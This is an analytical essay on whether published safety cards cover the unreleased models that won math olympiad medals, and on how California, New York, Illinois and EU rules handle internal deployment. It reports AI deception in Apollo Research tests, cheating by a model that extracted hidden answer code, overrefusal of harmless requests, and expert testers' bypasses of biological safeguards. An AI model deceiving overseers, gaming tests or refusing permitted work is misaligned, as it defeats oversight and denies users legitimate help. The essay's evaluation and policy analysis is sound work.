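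AI can now do mathematics far harder than contest problems. In the summer of 2025, Davis and Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy" a prediction that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year. *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026) reported that by March 2026 Tao was calling current models "ready for primetime" in both fields, and AI systems have since solved famous research problems. Davis and Marcus were right that the evidence was thin in July 2025, but they badly underestimated the progress that followed. That progress is good evidence that the ability shown in the contest extended well beyond olympiad problems, but much weaker evidence about ability in biology or hacking.

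### From mathematics to dangerous abilities

If the gold medals came from a general advance in reasoning, the same models might also have become better at planning a cyberattack or troubleshooting work on a pathogen, but those abilities may not have changed if the advance was confined to mathematics.

Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* compares how 15 benchmarks rank AI models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks that test the same kind of skill and 0.68 for those that test different kinds, so a model that does well in mathematics usually does well in coding and other reasoning too. But Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart inflates these figures, because a newer model beats a much older one at almost everything. The figures are weaker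 evidence about models of the same generation, which are the ones that a new model with one very high score should be compared with.

Models of the same generation differ in their strengths. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large common factor behind the scores and a second, of borderline significance, that separates models good at agentic tasks (carrying out multi-step work with tools) from models good at vision and mathematics. The second factor is named after Anthropic's Claude models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that this pattern held for most generations of Claude, although the gap in mathematics had nearly closed in two recent versions. Software engineering is probably closer than olympiad problems to hacking and AI research. Ranking models by mathematics alone would therefore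 have underrated Claude in areas where a safety evaluator has more cause to worry.

These correlations can't show what happens to a model's other abilities when its developer trains it harder on mathematics. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. They found that for most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other areas. The training method seemed to explain much of the difference between models. To check, they trained copies of one fairly small model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics problems alone. They trained some copies to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers.

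| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Medical questions | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Average of four non-reasoning tasks | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The imitation column shows results for the copy that learned from solutions that included the stronger model's full working. It improved at science and planning but got worse at programming and at everyday tasks such as following instructions. The copy that learned by reinforcement improved in every row.

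Huan and colleagues summarise the spread with a transferability index, which divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics and multiplies by 100. The reinforcement copy's high score of 79.6 on the other reasoning tests comes mostly from the planning test, where the starting score was so low that the relative gain was very large. On medical questions, the closest of these tests to applied biology, the gain was under three percentage points.

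OpenAI and Google both credited reinforcement learning for their results, so this experiment makes it somewhat more likely that their models improved outside mathematics. It also suggests that the improvement could be large in one area and slight in another. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a much larger model, and none of the tests measured a dangerous ability.

Even a good score in a biology contest would not by itself show how dangerous a model is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a would-be attacker to someone climbing a ladder with missing rungs. Some attackers already have most of the rungs, and a model may supply a few more. An evaluator needs to find out which rungs the model adds and whether the attacker would still fall short. The answer depends on the attacker's skills and equipment as well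 as the model, so no contest can measure it.

Evaluators test each kind of danger separately. In cybersecurity, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a benchmark from the testing company Irregular that measures whether a model can run code on someone else's machine, gain higher privileges there and reach a restricted network. The article reports that models are outgrowing even these specialised tests. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests for cyber and other security-critical abilities, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* concentrates on models released between 2022 and October 2025. A model that won a medal in July 2025 but was not released would fall outside the report's main scope.

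The link between contest scores and AI research ability is the hardest to judge. Hsu describes a model working steadily for hours on a problem without a simple answer. That sounds a lot like research, and such a model is probably better at it than its predecessors. But the IMO doesn't test whether a model can choose worthwhile questions, write large programs or learn from failed experiments, which an AI researcher also has to do.

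A score of 35 is not enough to determine whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, break into a company's network or take over a researcher's job. It also has no bearing on whether the model would deceive its users. The score was a good reason to run tests that address these questions, which can be done before a release. In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had eight days of access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the biological content filters on OpenAI's interface switched off. The model outscored every human expert on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. It also did well on tests that required it to carry out tasks, but SecureBio considered those results less conclusive.

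## Whether a released model's safety document covers its unreleased relative

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety document for a related model soon after the Olympiad. Google released its model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, eleven days after announcing its gold medal. OpenAI released its system card for GPT-5 on 7 August, nineteen days after its announcement. A defender of the companies could argue that related models share most of their risks, so separate cards for the contest models would largely repeat these two. On this view, the public waited less than three weeks for the information that mattered. The argument is stronger for Google than for OpenAI, because Google's released model was a close relative of its contest model.

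### Google's faster variant

Google released Deep Think to subscribers on its AI Ultra plan, which cost $250 a month (Willison, *Deep Think in the Gemini app*, 2025). Google's Logan Kilpatrick, quoted by Willison (2025), first announced it as the model "that won the IMO Gold Medal", then posted a correction saying that subscribers were getting a faster variation. Google explained in *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) that the gold-medal version took hours on complex problems, while the released version was quicker and reached bronze level in internal tests. Google also began sharing the gold-medal version, which had no model card of its own, with "a small group of mathematicians and academics".

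The released and contest versions seem to have had similar training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes almost exactly the mathematical training that Luong and Lockhart reported for the contest model. But the card doesn't mention the contest model, so readers have to learn of the connection from the release post.

The card does include scores on the 2025 IMO problems. The table converts them into points out of 42 and adds the official result.

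| Model | Attempts | Share of marks | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Best of 32 | 16.7% | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best of 32 | 31.6% | 13.3 |
| Deep Think, released version | One | 60.7% | 25.5 |
| Deep Think, gold-medal version | Official entry | 83.3% | 35.0 |

The gold-medal version scored 9.5 points more than the released one, a gap of more than a whole problem. Google wrote that it ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests on Deep Think because of "exceptional differences" from Gemini 2.5 Pro. On this exam, the released version beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 12.2 points, so the gap between the released and gold-medal versions was more than three-quarters as large. The comparison is rough, because the scoring conditions differed and Google presumably based its decision on more than one exam. Still, if the difference from Gemini 2.5 Pro justified the full set of tests, the gold-medal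 version warranted at least some further testing. Google may have done this without publishing the results.

Strictly, the card's dangerous-capability results don't come from the released version either. Google tested a "preliminary implementation" with a slightly different prompt and different server settings for long answers, and did not think these differences affected its conclusions. That is plausible for changes this small, but Google made no such judgement about the gold-medal version, which differed far more.

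### Which of Google's findings carry over

The card's most serious finding concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches Google's capability threshold in this area if it substantially increases the ability of someone with few resources to cause mass casualties. Google concluded that Deep Think had reached the lower alert threshold and that deciding whether it had also reached the capability threshold would require further study.

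Eight internal and seven external experts provided much of the evidence by working through attack scenarios with the model. They estimated that it helped an attacker substantially more than web searches did at some stages. In other tests, the model often gave more detailed answers than its predecessors but did not consistently get past all the main obstacles.

This warning almost certainly applies to the gold-medal version too. If the quick variant had enough knowledge to set off an alert, a version with similar training and more time to think very probably did as well. Reassuring results are harder to carry over, because the gold-medal version might have done better on the same tests. Deep Think solved only 3 of the 13 hardest hacking challenges, 3 of 11 challenges on situational awareness and 1 of 4 on stealth. Its average score on a set of AI research tasks was 0.96, where 1 matches a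 carefully prepared human solution.

Google does have a principled way to extend reassuring results to untested models. It can rely on the margin between its alert thresholds and its capability thresholds, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls a "safety buffer". This margin offers some reassurance about the gold-medal version on AI research and deception, where Deep Think had set off no alert, but none on CBRN weapons or help with cyberattacks, where Deep Think had reached the alert thresholds.

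Extra thinking time might have raised the dangerous-capability scores, but it is uncertain by how much. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that tests with a fixed computing budget can miss what newer models gain from a larger one, and recommends reporting results across a range of budgets. Other evidence suggests the gains can be small. When Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro for hacking ability, Deep Think mode showed no advantage even with a lot of computing, and did considerably worse once Google took the cost into account. METR let OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens (small chunks of text) on each software task, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. Extra thinking clearly helps with olympiad proofs, but these results suggest it may not help equally with every task.

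Longer thinking can also change how a model behaves. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which models became less accurate the longer they reasoned. Claude models were particularly prone to distraction by irrelevant details. Its safety tests suggested that extended reasoning may amplify concerning behaviour, and it recommends testing models across all the computing conditions they may meet in use. Google's alignment results for the quick variant are therefore weak evidence about how a version that reasons for hours would behave.

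The ordinary content-safety results are more likely to apply to the unreleased version if both versions had the same safety training. Deep Think did 16.3 points better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the main automated test of whether its text broke Google's content rules. It did 9.9 points worse at following instructions, because it refused too many harmless requests.

Google's internal safety council reviewed the product's launch based on a safety case that relied on filters, usage monitoring and account bans. Google did not state which of these safeguards applied to the mathematicians' version. Giving a model only to a few known academics protects strongly against misuse, perhaps more than any filter would, but it does much less to prevent theft of the model or harmful behaviour that no user asked for.

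### OpenAI's card for a different model

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers a fast model, a reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking, several smaller versions, and gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that runs the reasoning model with parallel computing. It does not mention the experimental model that won gold at the IMO. OpenAI had not presented GPT-5 as a version of that model, and according to The Decoder, Alexander Wei said that the two were unrelated and that a small team had developed the IMO model.

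ChatGPT agent may have been a closer relative, since Jerry Tworek said it came from the same reinforcement learning system, though with an older base model. OpenAI treated both ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The gpt-5-thinking rating was a precaution, because OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm but considered it "on the cusp" of doing so. These ratings are a good reason to suspect the experimental model deserved the same treatment. The cards can't show whether it also stayed below High in cybersecurity, as GPT-5 did.

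The strongest argument for extending the GPT-5 card to an unreleased relative is in METR's section of the card. METR judged that gpt-5-thinking was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, seriously mislead its developers about its capabilities, or survive independently as a rogue system. METR thought these conclusions would probably hold for a better model, as long as the improvement was no greater than the one from o3 to gpt-5-thinking.

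On the IMO problems, the experimental model was outside that margin. In MathArena's tests, OpenAI's o3 scored 7 points and GPT-5 scored about 16, a gain of 9, while the experimental model scored 35, a further gain of 19. Some of the difference may reflect computing budgets, and METR was concerned with autonomous work rather than mathematics. The experimental model could have been well within the margin on software tasks, but confirming that would have required testing it. METR later acknowledged a related weakness in its margin, which was circular because it defined future progress by the capabilities that progress produces. METR wrote that forecasts based on calendar time or computing would avoid this problem.

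METR also relied on background information from OpenAI, including the company's assurance that it knew of no techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve performance. OpenAI gave this assurance around the time of the IMO result. The assurance is compatible with that result because METR was asking about gpt-5-thinking, and the experimental model was a separate system. Outsiders can therefore receive an accurate assurance about one model and learn nothing from it about a stronger model at the same company.

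In The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*, OpenAI's Tworek said that the company would release an improved version in the coming months and that it had never released a narrowly focused model. He did not name the release, so his statement doesn't show which later system card covered the contest model's techniques.

Even a correct identification would have limited value, because risks can change quickly within a series. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models did not reach High capability in cybersecurity. By March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) was describing the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level. Behaviour changed too. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same testing software. In one task,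 the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

### The mixed entry at the ICPC

OpenAI's ICPC entry combined GPT-5 with the undocumented experimental model, which chose the solutions to submit. A card for GPT-5 covers only GPT-5, and the two models together can be far more capable than GPT-5 alone.

Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time and makes 50 independent attempts. The chance that at least one attempt is correct is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A selector that always picks a correct attempt when there is one would therefore succeed about 92% of the time, compared with 5% for someone who picks at random. Tests of the model on single attempts would miss nearly all of this difference.

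The selector matters most when a correct answer is hard to recognise. In OpenAI's capture-the-flag hacking tests, where a model must break in and retrieve a secret, OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if any of GPT-5's 12 attempts worked. An attacker can usually tell when a break-in has succeeded, so a better selector would add little to those results. Someone troubleshooting a laboratory procedure has no such signal and could benefit much more from a model that picks out the right advice.

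OpenAI recognised part of this problem. It ran its biology tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro as well as gpt-5-thinking, because parallel computing can raise scores and the model was already near the High threshold. It did not rerun its general safety tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro, since it considered the existing results "strong proxies". This shortcut is reasonable when the underlying model is the same, but the ICPC entry added a different model.

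A selector could also weaken the effect of safety training, because a model choosing the most useful of many responses might favour unacceptable ones. On difficult biology prompts written by expert testers, gpt-5-thinking's training alone produced an acceptable response 92.1% of the time. This hardly matters in a programming contest, but it would matter if OpenAI used the same arrangement for other work.

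### When one card can stand for another

Four conditions would make it reasonable to rely on a relative's card, and the GPT-5 card contains evidence for why three of them matter.

- **The same base model.** Much of what a model knows about biology or software comes from its initial training, before developers specialise it.
- **The same safety training.** Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that gpt-5-thinking acted deceptively in about 4% of its test runs. A "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests, did so in 28%.
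- **Tests at comparable compute.** OpenAI's decision to repeat the biology tests with parallel computing shows that it did not want to rely on the standard setting near a threshold.
- **The same safeguards.** Expert testers reported 46 possible ways around GPT-5's biological protections. Three produced specific information that OpenAI considered useful for making weapons, and a separate monitoring system would have blocked it. An internal version without that monitor would lack this protection.

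The contest models meet few of these conditions on the public evidence.

| Condition | Google's gold-medal version, compared with the Deep Think card | OpenAI's experimental model, compared with the GPT-5 card |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | Probably | Doubtful |
| Same safety training | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Tests at comparable compute | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Same safeguards | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

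The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, lets developers reuse safety evidence. Its safety chapter, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, says they need not repeat assessments that are "still appropriate" and tells them to consider the computing power available when a model runs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) adds that the code requires tests to match a model's expected use, for example by adjusting test-time compute.

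The code also has a clause on "safer models". *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains the clause using Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku as examples. If Anthropic can show that Opus, the most capable of the three, is safe, and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, the evidence for Opus can cover Sonnet too. The defence of Google and OpenAI requires the opposite inference, from a weaker model to a stronger one.

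METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 shows the kind of checks needed to extend findings to a stronger model. METR had already judged that modest progress beyond GPT-5 would be low-risk, but still spent two weeks checking whether the new model fitted that description. It measured the model's abilities and looked for important changes in architecture, training incentives and what the model had access to. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it could not independently verify.

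METR then forecast the next six months of progress, initially allowing that OpenAI might have been using similarly capable models internally 60 days before release. The ICPC announcement came 60 days after the IMO announcement, and OpenAI was still using an unreleased reasoning model to compete.

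## When laws and company policies require disclosure

The main laws on advanced AI were not yet in effect when OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their Olympiad results in July 2025. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, before the ICPC announcements in September. California's governor signed the first American law of this kind on 29 September 2025, twelve days after the ICPC announcements, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

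Under the American laws, a developer must publish a safety document about a particular model only when it gives that model to outsiders. Serious internal use also creates reporting duties, but those reports go to officials, who keep them confidential. The European rules are less clear.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 is a milder successor to SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total for a contest version of an existing model therefore includes the operations used to train the original.

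Neither OpenAI nor Google published a training figure for its contest model, so outsiders can't be certain that the law would have covered the models. A frontier model must also be "designed for generality of output". Davis and Marcus doubted that OpenAI's Olympiad model had the usual range of uses. If they had been right, OpenAI might have argued that the model fell outside such a law, though its own statements about using general-purpose methods would have made that harder to argue.

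The law mainly covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

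California law requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model" or a substantially changed version of an older one. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million ("large frontier developers") must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information satisfies the requirement, so the law in effect makes the industry's existing custom mandatory, with the same timing.

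SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model "available to a third party for use", or letting the third party copy it, modify it or build it into other software. The definition has no minimum number of users and no exception for experimental versions or previews. If SB 53 had been in force in early 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been above the computing threshold, Google's three-week delay in publishing the model's card would have broken the law.

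A company can let safety testers use an unreleased model without publishing anything, because giving outsiders access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count as deployment. Contest organisers probably have less access than testers, since they need only the model's answers.

SB 53 deals with internal use mainly through the safety framework, which a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish". The framework has to describe, among other things, how the company:

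- protects "unreleased model weights" from theft or tampering
- manages catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models"
- reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally"

This is a general document that does not have to name any model. Readers can learn from it what procedure the company follows, but not what the company found when it applied that procedure to its newest model.

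*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the law does not define "extensively". The word could refer to how long staff use a model, how many tasks they give it, how closely they connect it to other systems or how much they rely on its output. If ten researchers use a model all day, their company could plausibly argue that this is extensive use or that it isn't. The company also writes its own framework, and Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for it.

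A large developer must also send "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Officials may therefore hear about an unreleased model months before the public does. But the developer summarises only the assessments it has made, and the clause doesn't require a separate one for each model. Kwon and Casper add that officials don't receive the underlying test data and have no independent way to check the company's account. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, so a journalist can't request them.

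A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, whether or not the model is on sale. One example is a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. These reports are confidential too, though the state must produce anonymised annual summaries from 2027. The law also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose work involves the risk of such incidents. A researcher who prepares a model for a mathematics contest might not qualify.

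SB 53 also bars developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks, either. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

A post that reports a contest score without discussing risk is very unlikely to break this rule. A company could break it by writing that its gold-medal model posed no serious danger while holding test results that suggested otherwise. Unfortunately, this makes saying nothing about risk the safest legal choice for the company.

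### New York, Illinois and Washington

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing a core template. All three use the same computing and revenue thresholds, link the public report to deployment, and use nearly identical words to ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027. The amended text uses California's definition of "deploy" word for word (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). It also requires companies to provide summaries of internal-use risk every three months, unless a new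 state office agrees to a different schedule. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

New York is slightly stricter about the safety framework, which must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while a Californian framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" it. The new office can also make rules, which might let New York define "extensively". The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include a company's failure to follow its own framework.

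New York requires a large developer to register before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. The registration identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but not its models. The act also covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. That reasoning covers a chatbot sold in Manhattan, but not an unreleased model that a company trains and runs entirely in California or London.

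Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The enacted text, published by the Illinois General Assembly as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets no later start date for its deployment reports, internal-use summaries and ban on misleading statements, so they should apply from 1 January 2027. The duty to publish a safety framework starts a year later. The Senate-passed bill, also published by the General Assembly, has the same maximum penalties as New York's law.

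Illinois's definition of "deploy" has one extra exclusion. Outside access doesn't count if its main purpose is "researching, developing, or evaluating the frontier model". This could matter when a company gives academics access to an unreleased model.

Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the law's transparency section, including those on internal use. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the company has published, but does not have to test the models. The company must publish the audit report with redactions. This requirement goes further than the Californian and New York laws, in which Kwon and Casper found no independent means of verification when they compared the two in January 2026.

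Federal action has not created an equivalent duty. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions an executive order by President Trump aimed at limiting state AI regulation. New York and Illinois both completed their laws after that order. Crowell & Moring describe another order, which sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models and lets the director of the National Security Agency set the computing threshold for covered models.

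Kwon and Casper also examined a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. Its main sanction is a ban on deploying noncompliant models, but it defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". A company could therefore ignore a request about a purely internal model without being affected by the ban.

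### Whether the EU's AI Act reaches internal models

SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use, but the EU's AI Act does not. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from Apollo Research, calls it an open question whether the Act applies to internal models and examines the arguments on both sides.

Much of the difficulty comes from a distinction between AI systems and the models inside them. The act applies to a company "putting into service" an AI system, which includes supplying one "for own use in the Union". A coding assistant that a developer built for its staff in Paris would seem to fit. Pistillo also considers two arguments based on location. The act covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and some systems elsewhere if people in the EU use their output.

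The act's duties for general-purpose models apply more narrowly, to a company "placing on the market" such a model. A company that keeps a model to itself has not clearly done that. Kwon and Casper rely on Recital 97, an explanatory passage that precedes the act's articles. Under it, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service. On this reading, most models in real internal use would be covered, because staff need an interface, tools and access to files and so rarely use a bare model.

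The same recital also contains an exception for a company's own model when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could say that its research assistant qualifies, but an opponent could reply that a model that helps build the company's next product is essential to that product. It is hard to say which argument would win, because nobody has yet tested the limits of the exception.

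Two further exclusions concern research. Article 2(8) excludes "research, testing or development activity" before a company markets a model or puts a system into service. Article 2(6) excludes systems that exist "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo, and Kwon and Casper, read both narrowly. In their view, Article 2(8) covers only work done before internal deployment, and a company that uses a model to speed up its commercial AI development is not doing scientific research under Article 2(6). Even on this narrow reading, running a model on olympiad problems looks like testing under Article 2(8).

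The act's voluntary Code of Practice dates from 10 July 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among the first to sign it. Delaney and colleagues note that the code defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, including those from its ability to automate AI research, and protect against sabotage or theft by insiders or the model itself.

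The most informative document under the code is the Model Report, which companies send to the European AI Office. It must describe how the company has used the model, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". But the report is due on "placing a model on the market", so whether an internal model needs one also depends on the disputed meaning of that phrase. If it doesn't need one, Kwon and Casper expect officials to receive mainly the company's general framework and reports of serious incidents.

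A company must update a Model Report when the model's capabilities change materially, and the code gives an "increase in inference compute" as an example. The released and gold-medal versions of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think differ in a similar way. If they counted as one model, the gold-medal version might require an update, but the company would make the initial judgement about whether the change was material.

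Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring general-purpose models into compliance if they placed them on the market before 2 August 2025, according to ITM (2025). Google released Deep Think one day before that cutoff, while OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after it, too late for the extension.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all address internal risks in their safety frameworks. Delaney and colleagues, writing in April 2026, cite a passage from each:

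| Company | Framework | What it covers inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Safeguards must withstand malicious insiders as well as outsiders, and misaligned models |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Illustrative safeguards for "high-stakes internal deployments" where a model might undermine human control |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | A capability threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" |

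Google writes most directly about internal deployment, but it calls its safeguards "illustrative," which commits the company to little. Anthropic treats sabotage by its own AI systems as a distinct threat. OpenAI's passage sets a standard for safeguards in general.

Pistillo shows that the 2025 versions of all three frameworks also covered models that could automate AI research. Google DeepMind's, for instance, had a threshold for a model that could "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. A company would probably use such a model internally before selling it, so testing only at release would be too late.

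None of the passages in the table is a promise to tell the public about an unreleased model. Anthropic has gone furthest in practice. It published a risk report in February 2026, and it gave METR internal materials and answers to its questions for a review of an earlier report on sabotage, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding tool, to monitor and debug training runs for new versions of Codex. This is useful information about internal use, but not a safety assessment.

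These frameworks were voluntary in the summer of 2025. SB 53 has since made them enforceable by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A company that promised a public report on every powerful internal model would now be legally required to produce it. That makes the promise more valuable to the public, but also gives the company a reason not to make it. The company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

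### Three cases

A large developer with a new model above the computing threshold might only run it on contest problems, let its staff use it for daily research, or give it to selected mathematicians. The table shows what the rules would require in each case.

| Rule | In force | Contest problems only | Daily research by staff | Selected mathematicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: public report | Since January 2026 | No | No | Yes, unless they are mainly evaluating or developing the model |
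| SB 53: company's published framework | Since January 2026 | Yes, at least for securing the weights | Yes, with a risk review if use is "extensive" | Yes, with a risk review if this is deployment |
| SB 53: confidential summary | Since January 2026 | Only if the company has assessed internal-use risk | Yes, of any assessment made | Only for the company's own use |
| SB 53: ban on misleading statements | Since January 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
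| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | As in California, if the model has a New York link | As in California, if the model has a New York link | As in California, if the model has a New York link |
| SB 315 | From January 2027, framework from 2028 | As in California | As in California | As in California, but research on the model is also exempt |
| EU Model Report, for signatories | Since August 2025 for new models | Probably not | Disputed | Possibly, if any of them are in the EU |
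| Company frameworks | Voluntary in 2025, enforceable in California since 2026 | Testing on the company's own schedule | Testing and internal safeguards | Testing, with safeguards that depend on the company |

In July 2025, only the voluntary frameworks and the companies' earlier promises to governments applied. By the September announcements, the EU's rules were also in force, but they probably required nothing for a model used only in contests. If OpenAI or Google announced the same results in December 2026 and had done nothing else with the model, the company still would not have to publish a safety document.

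If staff used the model daily, the company would have to follow its framework and include any assessment of internal-use risk in its next summary to California, but the public would not necessarily see any of this. Kwon and Casper warn that these summaries can quickly go out of date. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further and connect it to new tools throughout February. By March the model could be considerably more capable, even if the company had judged each change too small to report. OpenAI's contest entries may be a similar case, since the company may have used successive versions of its experimental model between July and September.

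The mathematicians are the hardest case. Google shared its gold-medal version with a small group of them in August 2025. If SB 53 had applied, Google's duty to publish a report first would have depended on why they had access. Mathematicians who use a model to work on theorems are third parties using it, so Google would have had to publish, but no report would have been due if they were mainly there to find the model's weaknesses. Illinois's exclusion for "researching" probably wouldn't help Google much, since it covers research on the model rather than research with it.

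Google could also argue that the gold-medal version was the released model with more thinking time, and so was neither new nor "substantially modified". Under SB 53, a developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified, which gives the developer considerable room to treat the card for a related, released model as sufficient. But a company that gives a new model to outsiders for their own work is not exempt from disclosure because the group is small, so Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview may have been a legal requirement as well as a voluntary choice.

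### Whether publicity triggers anything

None of these laws requires a company to publish a safety report because it announced a contest result, and the announcement does not change the company's other reporting duties. Only the bans on misleading statements apply to the announcement itself, and they cover only what the company says about catastrophic risk or its safety framework.

Publicity can still help regulators indirectly. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials must know an internal model exists before they can ask about it, but often can't find out unless the company tells them. A contest announcement reveals that the model exists, who built it and how well it performs on at least one demanding task. An official in California could then check whether the company's next confidential summary mentions the model. If it doesn't, the official can't tell from the summary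 alone whether the company judged the model's internal use harmless or never assessed it.

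## How the practice continued with the mathematical results of 2026

In 2026, AI companies moved from entering their unreleased models in student contests to giving them research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains the change. Benchmarks can miss the hardest parts of research, such as sustaining a long argument or choosing the right abstractions, and OpenAI thought new research was perhaps the best way to evaluate the next generation of models.

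The mathematical evidence improved over the year because OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish proofs in Lean that anyone could check by computer. The safety information showed no similar improvement. OpenAI published some safety information two months after one announcement and a month after another. In several other cases, the developer didn't name the model, so it is hard to tell whether any later system card covered it.

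### First Proof

First Proof was a set of ten unpublished problems that eleven mathematicians took from their own research. In February 2026, they gave AI systems one week to solve the problems. *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026) reports that publicly available models such as ChatGPT and Gemini could solve only two.

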